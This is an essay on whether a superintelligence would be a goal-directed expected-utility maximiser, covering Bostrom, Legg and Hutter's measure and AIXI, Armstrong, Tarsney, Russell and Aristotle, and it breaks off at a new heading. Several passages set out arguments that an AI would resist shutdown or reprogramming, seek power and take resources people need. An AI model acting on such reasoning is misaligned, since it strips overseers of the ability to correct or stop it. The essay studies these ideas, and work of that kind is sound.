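# Whether a superintelligence would be a rational agent that maximises utility, and where that idea of intelligence comes from

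## The question and the terms it uses

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He leaves open how such an intellect would work and whether it would be conscious. It might be a computer program, a simulation of a human brain on fast hardware, or a very well-organised network of people and machines. A program that outplays every human at chess does not qualify, because it is good at only one thing.

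Much writing about the dangers of superintelligence assumes a particular picture of how it would behave. In that picture the system has a goal, works out which of its possible actions would serve the goal best, and takes that action. Decision theorists have a precise version of the same picture, which they call an expected utility maximiser. Whether great intelligence would bring this kind of behaviour with it is a disputed question, and it runs together three claims:

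- Intelligence is instrumental rationality, which means skill in choosing effective means to whatever ends one has, without judging the ends.
- A superintelligence would be an agent with goals of its own.
- A superintelligence would maximise expected utility.

The claim about instrumental rationality is a definition, so no experiment could refute it. People accept or reject it according to how well it fits ordinary usage and how useful it is. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) adopts it because anyone who wants to know what a powerful system would do needs to know how good the system is at getting results, whether or not its aims are sensible. The claims about agency and maximising are predictions, which could turn out false even if everyone agreed on the definition. The prediction about maximising is more demanding, since an agent can pursue a goal in many ways without maximising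 anything.

### Agents and their goals

In computer science, "agent" often means any system that perceives its surroundings and acts in them, even a thermostat. The dispute about superintelligence concerns agents in a stronger sense, systems that act to achieve their own goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an artificial agent roughly as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals.

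A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would want computers and electricity only as means to that goal. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't calculate digits while it is off. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and only an instrumental goal for another. Most people, unlike this machine, want to survive for its own sake as well as for what they can do while alive.

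### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome to represent how strongly an agent prefers some outcomes to others. The numbers need not measure pleasure, money or moral worth, so an agent that cares only about paperclips can have a utility function, as can one that cares about helping others.

Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an action is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the utility of that outcome, added up over all the outcomes the action might have:

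EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* stands for each outcome in turn, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest sum.

Suppose a driverless van has to take a parcel across town, by motorway or back roads. Its utility is 1 if it arrives early, 0.8 if it arrives on time and 0 if it arrives late. On the motorway it has a 70% chance of arriving early and a 30% chance of meeting a traffic jam and arriving late. On the back roads it has a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of arriving late.

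- Motorway: (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.70
- Back roads: (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.72

The back roads have a slightly higher expected utility, so the van takes them, although only the motorway offers a chance of the best outcome. If arriving on time were worth only 0.6 to the van, the back roads would have an expected utility of 0.54 and the van would take the motorway. Only its preferences would have changed, not its beliefs about the traffic. Expected utility is a theory of instrumental rationality because nothing in the calculation marks either set of preferences as mistaken.

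The size of the numbers has no meaning by itself. If the van multiplied every utility by 100 and added 5, the two routes would come to 75 and 77, and it would still make the same choice. The 0.8 means that the van ranks a certain arrival on time equally with a gamble that has an 80% chance of an early arrival and a 20% chance of a late one. An agent's preferences fit this kind of scale only if they meet the axioms of expected utility theory, one of which rules out circular preferences.

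Nobody could build a perfect maximiser of the most general kind. In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes an ideal agent that starts with a probability for every way the world could be, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. He points out that even a world containing only one monitor with a million pixels, each either on or off, has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states. That is more than the number of computations expected ever to take place in the observable universe. So the prediction that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility has to mean that it would come close to this ideal, or behave much as if it had reached it.

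### How the three claims come apart

Someone could accept the definition and still doubt that a superintelligence would have goals, as the example of a search engine shows. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that Google's search engine was arguably the greatest AI system yet built. It finds pages that serve the user's purpose, whatever that is, which is a narrow form of skill in finding means to ends. It can become much better at this without acquiring a purpose of its own. A superintelligence might in principle do the same across every subject, answering questions and drawing up plans while its users supplied all the aims.

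Tarsney calls it "a matter of debate, and not at all obvious" whether a sufficiently capable AI system must be an agent. He still expects people to build agents, because systems that carry out complex plans on their own can replace human labour and are worth a great deal of money. Developers already turn language models into agents by placing them inside larger programs that take an objective from a user, have the model plan how to achieve it, then carry out the plan and adjust it as results come in. If superintelligent agents arrive this way, the prediction of agency will have come true for commercial reasons, and whether intelligence required agency will remain unsettled. The prediction also doesn't depend on a particular definition of intelligence, since someone who thinks that real intelligence includes wisdom about ends can still expect companies to build powerful systems that pursue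 goals.

People are agents with goals, but they do not consistently maximise expected utility. Bounded rationality is the idea that limits on computation and foresight shape how people decide. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a classic statement of it, that human efforts at rationality are at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the ideal in game theory. Bostrom writes that human goals can also be inconsistent with one another, and that people often let their final values drift. For example, someone who doesn't care much for children now may decide to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake later.

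People fall short of ideal rationality partly because their computing power is limited. A superintelligence would have more, which gives some reason to expect it to come closer to the ideal. But more computing power would not necessarily make it fully rational, or turn a mind with many conflicting aims into one with a single ranking of outcomes. Bostrom allows for this, writing that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". Tarsney, who assumes expected utility maximisation in order to prove theorems about power, calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption".

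A chess program comes closest of the three to a maximiser. It looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best score. Experts in the 1950s thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human thought. Bostrom recounts that a special-purpose algorithm on fast processors turned out to be enough, and the resulting program only plays chess.

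Even in chess, the score can be wrong. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an essay about one of the strongest chess programs, describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human player can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, which relies heavily on deep search, rates White as clearly winning until the moves play out. Such errors hardly affect its results, since programs like it easily beat the best human players. In November 2020, another program, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after giving up two pawns. The errors matter more for the concept of intelligence, because they show that a system can pick the highest-scoring option every time and still lack general intelligence, and that it can choose badly when the scores are wrong.

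### Three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book

In *Critique of Superintelligence*, James Fodor (2018) argues that Bostrom's book uses the word "intelligence" in three different senses and that its main argument depends on switching between them.

On page 22, Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a system performs the cognitive tasks that humans perform. These tasks are many and varied, and may depend on largely unrelated skills. On pages 70 to 76, he treats intelligence as a quantity on a single scale. A diagram places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein along one line, and an equation represents intelligence as a variable, *I*, that grows over time. On page 107, he uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning.

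Fodor then asks which sense of intelligence each step of the argument needs. Bostrom expects that a machine which surpassed humans might improve itself, then repeatedly use its greater intelligence to improve itself further. The reason to think this could start is that humans can design AI, which relies on the sense given on page 22. The reason to expect rapid growth is the equation. If the system supplies all the effort that goes into improving it, and each improvement is as hard as the last, then the rate of growth is proportional to *I* and intelligence grows exponentially. This second step requires intelligence to be a single number.

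Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to acquire "superpowers", including strategy, hacking, scientific research and the manipulation of people. Fodor thinks this is plausible for a system that can do everything humans can do, but much less plausible for one that is only good at planning. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, however absurd. Fodor grants that this is plausible for skill at means–ends reasoning. But human cognitive tasks also include pondering moral dilemmas and questioning one's own desires, and Fodor finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a system proficient in all of them would remain convinced that it had reason only to make paperclips.

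Fodor sums up the case with a rating of four outcomes under each sense of the word:

| Outcome | Performing human cognitive tasks | A quantity on one scale | Skill at means–ends reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
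| No change to its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

Fodor assigned these ratings and admits they are vague and subjective. Some are open to challenge. One reader replied that a system could improve itself along several dimensions at once. This is a fair point, because self-improvement can compound wherever the abilities used to design AI strengthen one another, even if no single number measures them all. The same reader observed that some people who understood literature deeply and were talented at moral philosophy still had terrible desires.

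Ability at every human task, a position on a single scale and efficient pursuit of a fixed goal are separate properties. Anyone who infers one from another needs a reason beyond the fact that the word "intelligent" covers them all. But the charge of switching senses is also too hasty as it stands, because one system could have all three properties, and an argument can rely on a different one at each step if there are grounds for ascribing each of them to the system. Bostrom does say on page 107 which sense the orthogonality thesis uses.

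### What depends on the answer

The answer determines how much anyone could predict about a superintelligence's behaviour from knowing only that it is intelligent. If the system meets only the definition, an observer knows that it can find good means to an end, but nothing about what it will do. If it is also an agent, Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals applies, and for a wide range of final goals it would have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, though the particular steps it took might surprise everyone. If it maximises expected utility, Tarsney can prove general results about when it would seek power. But these results leave many of its options unranked without some knowledge of its final goals, and they are most predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power.

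Several positions reject some part of this picture. Some philosophers hold that intelligence includes ends-rationality, the ability to choose or revise one's ends for good reasons. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes intelligence pluralists, who think that intelligence is several abilities, each tied to its context, which no single scale can rank. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that intelligent behaviour depends on a particular kind of body in a particular environment. Others think that a superintelligence need not be an agent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an intelligence flexible enough for an unpredictable world needs many values that balance one another, rather than a single utility function.

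## The case for defining intelligence as success in achieving goals

### The standard model

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Perceiving, learning and reasoning count towards intelligence because they help a system act successfully. A robot that learns to recognise doors becomes more intelligent in this sense because it can now get out of the room.

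Russell calls the usual way of building such machines the standard model. People fix an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A navigation program, for example, gets a destination and a quantity to minimise, such as travel time, and searches for the route that minimises it. A reinforcement learning system gets a reward signal and learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward over time. Economists, statisticians and control engineers work in much the same way, each maximising or minimising some quantity.

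When AI became a field in the 1940s and 1950s, some researchers wanted to imitate human thought, but according to Russell, the field settled on rational action, an idea he traces to Aristotle. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, he also said that the field had borrowed a "widely accepted and constructive definition of human intelligence" from the 1950s, but he gave no source. McCarty (2021), in *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*, a post to an email list for humanities scholars, asked whether any reader recognised the definition. McCarty thought people had instead redefined human intelligence to match machines.

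Psychologists in the 1950s did hold similar views, though it's less clear that the definition was widely accepted. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects dozens of expert definitions. In 1937 Walter Bingham defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, and David Wechsler, who designed a widely used IQ test, wrote of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with one's environment. Robert Sternberg came closest to Russell's wording in 2003, when he described skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life. But Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for American use, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly.

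### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter looked for what the expert definitions had in common. They concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had already proposed this definition in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), adding that it describes what they want machines to do. The definition doesn't list abilities such as memory or reasoning. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, so a machine could be intelligent through abilities that humans lack.

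Intelligence should be measured by expected success, since luck can make a foolish choice turn out well. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will keep saying yes, unaware that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and live, but that would not make them the more intelligent player.

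To turn the definition into mathematics, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ stands for each environment in turn. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

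K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it with a loop, while a long random string usually has a high K because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight in the sum.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. IQ tests score 10 as the right answer, so a preference for simplicity is already part of how they measure intelligence.

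Suppose there were only three environments:

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fairly simple | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Complex | 10 | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |

- Agent A: (0.9 × 1/4) + (0.8 × 1/8) + (0 × 1/1024) = 0.325
- Agent B: (0.5 × 1/4) + (0.5 × 1/8) + (1 × 1/1024) ≈ 0.188

Agent A scores far higher, although it fails completely in the complex environment, where Agent B is perfect. B's perfect result adds less than 0.001 to its score, about as much as A could gain by raising its reward in the simple environment from 0.9 to 0.904. Complex environments can still matter collectively, because there are far more of them, but excelling in just one adds almost nothing to an agent's score.

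This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. That suits a measure of generality, but it makes the score a poor guide to choosing a system for a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving car, which would drive better than the agent with the highest score because it starts with a great deal of knowledge about roads.

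### AIXI and the table of answers

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It calculates the reward each course of action would bring in each environment, then takes the action with the highest expected total. AIXI is therefore an expected utility maximiser whose utility is reward. No computer could run it, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

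AIXI most directly links this definition of intelligence to the prediction that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility. If intelligence is success across environments, a perfectly intelligent agent would be a perfect maximiser. The link is weaker for agents that are even slightly imperfect. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that an ordinary program could get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's early moves in a stored table and then repeating a single action for ever. Their version of the measure gives less and less weight to later rewards, so what the program does after a long enough start hardly affects its score. The program would behave like a maximiser for a while without calculating any expected utilities.

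Such a table would be impossibly large, but the philosopher Ned Block used a similar one to argue that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. He said that a machine could hold a conversation by looking up every reply, and nobody would call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how a machine works inside if it can solve a huge range of problems. Understanding and consciousness also matter to them only if they affect performance. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a machine can do, but it won't satisfy anyone who uses "intelligent" to describe how a mind works.

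Nobody can calculate an exact score either, because the formula contains K. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by testing an agent on a large sample of randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports tying intelligence to the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the measure would need another argument for giving simple environments so much more weight than complex ones.

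### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any two such machines can simulate each other using a translator program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. Someone predicting a long sequence would therefore make at most a fixed number of extra mistakes.

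But in the Legg–Hutter formula, a difference of eight bits in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of 256. Suppose that on another machine the simple environment in the table had a K of 10 and the complex one a K of 2. Agent A would score about 0.101 and Agent B about 0.313, so their ranking would reverse although neither had changed its behaviour.

Leike and Hutter prove that such effects can be extreme. For any fixed rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one world. This world behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule, but once the agent disobeys, it never receives any reward again. If AIXI uses this machine, it will obey for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. It never discovers that the threat is empty, because an agent that never breaks the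 rule observes the same things whether or not the threat is real.

AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum when it uses one reference machine and the test uses another. An agent that does nothing can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the test uses a suitable reference machine. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", although Hutter helped to invent it.

Defenders can answer that nobody would choose such a peculiar machine. Legg and Hutter had already noticed in 2007 that the choice of machine could change how agents rank. They proposed using only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a trusted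 machine using a short translator. This leaves open which machine to trust, and it might not exclude the troublesome machines, since one that made AIXI obey whenever it expected a reward above 0.001 would need at most 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine.

Another answer is to change the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI does better when it explores more, for example through Thompson sampling. An agent using this method picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. An agent that explored enough would eventually break the rule and learn that nothing happens. But exploration can be dangerous, because some threats are real. It also doesn't change the measure of intelligence, so the agent's score would still depend on the reference machine.

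The objection defeats the claim to have found a single objective scale of intelligence, but it weakens the informal definition much less. People can still compare how well two systems achieve goals, as long as they specify the environments and how much each one counts.

### Why high intelligence could go with any goal

Much of the support for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis comes from defining intelligence as skill in finding means. According to the thesis, how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A navigation program, for example, can look for the fastest route or the one that passes the most cake shops. The programmer only has to change how the program scores routes, and it searches equally well for either. Bostrom expects the same of a superintelligence, which could use its skill at prediction and planning to pursue any goal.

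Bostrom illustrates the point with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be superb at planning and so count as highly intelligent in his sense. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a system might be an excellent planner but lack the abilities needed to grasp them.

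Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He thinks "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", which has too many connotations. His argument depends on whether an agent can achieve its goals effectively in general situations, whatever goes on inside it. The change of word makes the thesis easier to accept, because most people would hesitate to call a machine wise if it cared only about paperclips, but few would deny that it could make them efficiently.

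Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be less intelligent would soon lose its intelligence, and a goal that takes twenty years to check would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. To defend the thesis for the remaining goals, he first cites AIXI, which pursues whatever its reward signal measures. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since extended AIXI to maximise a wide class of utility functions instead of only rewards.

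AIXI can't exist, so Armstrong asks what someone must believe to deny the thesis for real machines. They would have to name a goal that no efficient machine could have, and hold that a rich society determined to build such a machine would fail even with a million years to work on it. Armstrong adds that they would also have to believe the society could not achieve the goal itself, since a society can be regarded as an efficient system pursuing a goal. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

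Leike and Hutter's results do little to weaken this argument. AIXI can perform terribly with a badly chosen reference machine, but Armstrong needs only one reference machine that works for any given goal. The argument shows that intelligent machines with strange goals are possible, not that they are likely, and Armstrong presents the thesis to AI designers mainly as a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals. The argument also depends on the thin meaning of "intelligence", which critics of the thesis dispute.

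### Goals that serve almost any other goal

Even if intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals, it may still be possible to predict some of what a superintelligence would do. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have a number of "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea into his instrumental convergence thesis, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals because these help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, and we don't say they have a drive to do it.

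The goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists, and those that later writers have added, include:

- staying in existence
- keeping one's present final goals
- becoming better at thinking
- gaining information and resources
- keeping one's options open

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to resist anyone who would reprogram it to want as few as possible, since the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom thinks that software agents may care more about preserving their goals than about surviving, because a copy with the same goals could carry on the work. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals.

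Most of these goals are forms of power, and Tarsney investigates mathematically whether agents with unknown goals would seek it. He considers an expected utility maximiser whose utility function comes from a random process that favours no outcome. An option gives the agent more power if it allows a wider range of results, including results that are only probable. If one option offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

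Real choices are rarely like this, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that for such choices, no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts the agent's choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The "veto" option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The "boost" option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6.

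| | Expected utility of veto | Expected utility of boost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the veto to protect itself from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please takes the boost.

The prediction becomes stronger if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to pursue it. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict rather little in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and none could hope to control everything. He also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Developers might give them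 goals that make them averse to power or that would make their power harmless.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this way of thinking to the systems that AI companies are trying to build. They describe intelligence as predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. They argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will tend to make it steer towards goals of its own, which its developers won't be able to choose precisely. Almost any such goal would give a superintelligence a use for the resources that people need to live, and they expect it to be powerful enough to take them. Tarsney's results predict the most in this case. The argument depends heavily on whether one system could gain that kind of advantage over everyone else.

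### Russell's reservations

Russell shares much of this worry and blames the standard model for it. He considers the definition "perfectly reasonable" for humans, who have objectives of their own. He thinks the mistake was applying it to machines by giving them fixed objectives. People can't describe everything they care about completely and correctly, so a sufficiently capable machine will pursue an objective that differs from what they want, and it may act in advance to stop anyone from interfering.

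He proposes that machines should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. He and his colleagues have studied this idea in what they call assistance games, in which a person knows what counts as a good result and a robot has to bring it about. The robot can learn what the person wants only from what they say and do.

Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it first lets the person switch it off, and the person does so only when the plan is bad, the expected value rises to 0.6, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. But if the person made the wrong decision more than 40% of the time, the robot would expect to do better by ignoring them. Russell acknowledges that human error also makes it harder to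 learn what people want. For example, a machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed that every move was rational would conclude that the person had wanted to lose.

The robot in this example still maximises expected utility, and its actions are still intelligent because they can be expected to achieve an objective. But its uncertainty removes its reason to avoid being switched off. Goal-directed intelligence therefore leads to self-preservation in fewer cases than the usual examples suggest, because those examples assume an agent that knows exactly what it is trying to achieve.

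Russell also denies that AI can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. A search engine, for example, has an excellent memory but can't plan at all, while a chess program plans very well but can't remember. He expects no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, because machines will be far ahead of people at many things by the time they are competent at everything. Legg and Hutter start from almost the same definition but get a single number by adding up results from different environments using fixed weights. Russell's definition has no such weights, so it can rank two systems with the same objective without implying which is more intelligent overall.

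## What Aristotle said about deliberation, cleverness and practical wisdom

Russell traces his definition of intelligence to a remark Aristotle made in the fourth century BC: "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." The remark comes from Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a work about how to live well, and the passage around it describes the kind of reasoning Russell has in mind. But Aristotle treated deliberation as only one use of reason, and in Book VI he argues that someone can be very good at finding means and still lack wisdom.

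### How deliberation works

Aristotle says that people deliberate only about things that they can bring about themselves and whose outcome is uncertain. Nobody deliberates about the solstices or the weather, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the distant Scythians. People deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics, because they have worked out its methods less exactly.

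Aristotle says that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and looks for a way to reach it. If there are several ways, they look for the easiest and best. If there is only one, they ask what it requires, then what that requires, until they come to something they can do at once. Aristotle compares this to analysing a geometrical construction. They then start with the step they discovered last. If they come to an impossible step, such as getting money when none is available, they give up the search. A step counts as possible if their friends could do it for them.

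Deliberation starts from an end that people take as given and stops at plain facts they can see for themselves, such as whether something is bread. If they deliberated about everything, they would never finish.

This procedure comes closest to maximising when it involves choosing the easiest and best of several ways. But Aristotle doesn't explain how to weigh ease against quality, or how to compare an excellent result that is unlikely with a modest one that is nearly certain.

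In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle asks why thinking sometimes leads to movement. He answers with what scholars call the practical syllogism. An ordinary syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, as in "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal." In the practical version, one premise concerns what is good, the other what is possible, and the conclusion is an action. For example, a man needs a covering and a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes a coat. If the coat requires B, and B requires A, he starts by getting A.

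Not every action needs this much thought. A thirsty animal that notices something to drink will drink it straight away, and Aristotle writes that desire takes the place of inquiry. But thought never produces action without desire. In Book VI of the *Ethics*, he writes that intellect by itself "moves nothing" and leads to action only when it aims at an end. If he is right, a mind could reason very well and still do nothing, so intelligence alone would not make a system an agent.

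### A program that reasons from ends to means

In 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made a prediction that Russell quotes. They expected machines "in a visible future" to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had ever tackled. At about that time, they and the programmer Cliff Shaw were developing the General Problem Solver, which used a method called means–ends analysis:

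1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference between them.
2. Look for an operator, meaning an action that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the action is possible now, take it. If not, make it a new goal to bring about whatever the action requires, and start again from step 1.

Suppose that someone wants to hang a picture on a brick wall. Means–ends analysis would produce this chain of goals:

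| Goal | Action that would achieve it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Have the picture on the wall | Hang it from a screw | There is no screw in the wall |
| Have a screw in the wall | Drill a hole for it | The drill's battery is flat |
| Have a working drill | Charge the battery | None |

The person therefore begins by plugging in the charger, which came last in the analysis, as Aristotle described. If the charger were broken, they would look for another action, such as borrowing a neighbour's drill.

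Aristotle's deliberator starts from the end and works backwards, while the General Problem Solver starts from the gap between the present and the goal, and works backwards only when a useful action isn't yet possible. Aristotle's deliberator also looks for the easiest and best way to reach the end, whereas the program accepts the first solution it finds. People gave the program its goals, along with descriptions of the available actions and the differences each could reduce. So a system can reason from ends to means without maximising anything or having goals of its own.

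### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls skill in achieving any proposed end *deinotēs*, or cleverness. He says it deserves praise if the end is noble, but is "the power of the villain" if the end is base. Cleverness in this sense is almost exactly what Bostrom means by intelligence when he defends the orthogonality thesis.

Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from *phronēsis*, or practical wisdom, which some translators call prudence. A person with practical wisdom deliberates well about how to live, not only about some particular matter such as health. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good aims. Aristotle argues that all reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is good. Only a good person sees the right premise, because vice distorts people's view of it, so nobody can be practically wise without being good.

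Aristotle had already described a bad man who is clever enough to get what he set out to get. In one sense the man has deliberated correctly, he writes, but what he has got is "a great evil", so he has not deliberated well. To deliberate well, a person must reach a good end by the right means and in a reasonable time. Someone who arrives at the right action through false reasoning has not deliberated well either. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require the reasoning to be correct.

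Aristotle also contrasts practical wisdom with craft. An expert who makes a mistake on purpose is a better craftsman than one who makes it by accident. A doctor who knows how to cure people also knows how to poison them, and is no less skilled for it. But someone who does wrong deliberately has less practical wisdom than someone who does it by accident. People therefore cannot use practical wisdom for bad purposes, as they can a craft.

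So Aristotle would probably have accepted the orthogonality thesis for cleverness and rejected it for practical wisdom. The rejection would tell engineers little about what they could build, because he defines practical wisdom as including good aims. He also doesn't suggest that bad aims spoil other kinds of thinking. He writes that pleasure and pain can ruin people's judgement about what to do, but not about whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, so on his account a machine with terrible goals could still be an excellent mathematician.

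### Theoretical wisdom and the measure of goods

Aristotle also recognised *sophia*, or theoretical wisdom, which concerns truths that could not be otherwise, and he ranked it above practical wisdom. Fuentes (2025), in *The Necessity of Practical Wisdom*, discusses Aristotle's comparison of theoretical and practical wisdom to health and medicine. Medicine has no authority over health, but directs treatment for the sake of health and helps to bring it about. Practical wisdom likewise helps to bring about theoretical wisdom.

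Some scholars conclude that practical wisdom only supplies the money, leisure and good health needed for a life of contemplation. Fuentes objects that this would make practical wisdom a craft, which always aims at some further product, whereas Aristotle holds that good action is its own end. Fuentes argues instead that people can't develop theoretical wisdom until they are practically wise. Russell's definition values reasoning for the actions it makes possible, but on either interpretation, that is not why Aristotle values theoretical wisdom, which he considers the highest intellectual excellence.

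Another difference is that a utility function puts every outcome on one scale. In *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire* (1980), the philosopher David Wiggins interprets a passage in the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's other major work on ethics, as a denial that all goods have a common measure. But in *On the Soul*, Aristotle writes that anyone deciding between two actions has to measure them by a single standard, because they are pursuing whichever is greater. The passages are consistent if the standard can change from one decision to the next. A traveller might compare roads by their length and inns by their comfort.

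Even if Wiggins is right, an agent could still have a utility function, because the numbers only represent how the agent ranks outcomes and gambles. Someone could prefer an old friendship to any sum of money without measuring both in the same units. The difficulty arises if a person can't rank two goods and doesn't regard them as equally good.

### Whether Aristotle thought that people reason about ends

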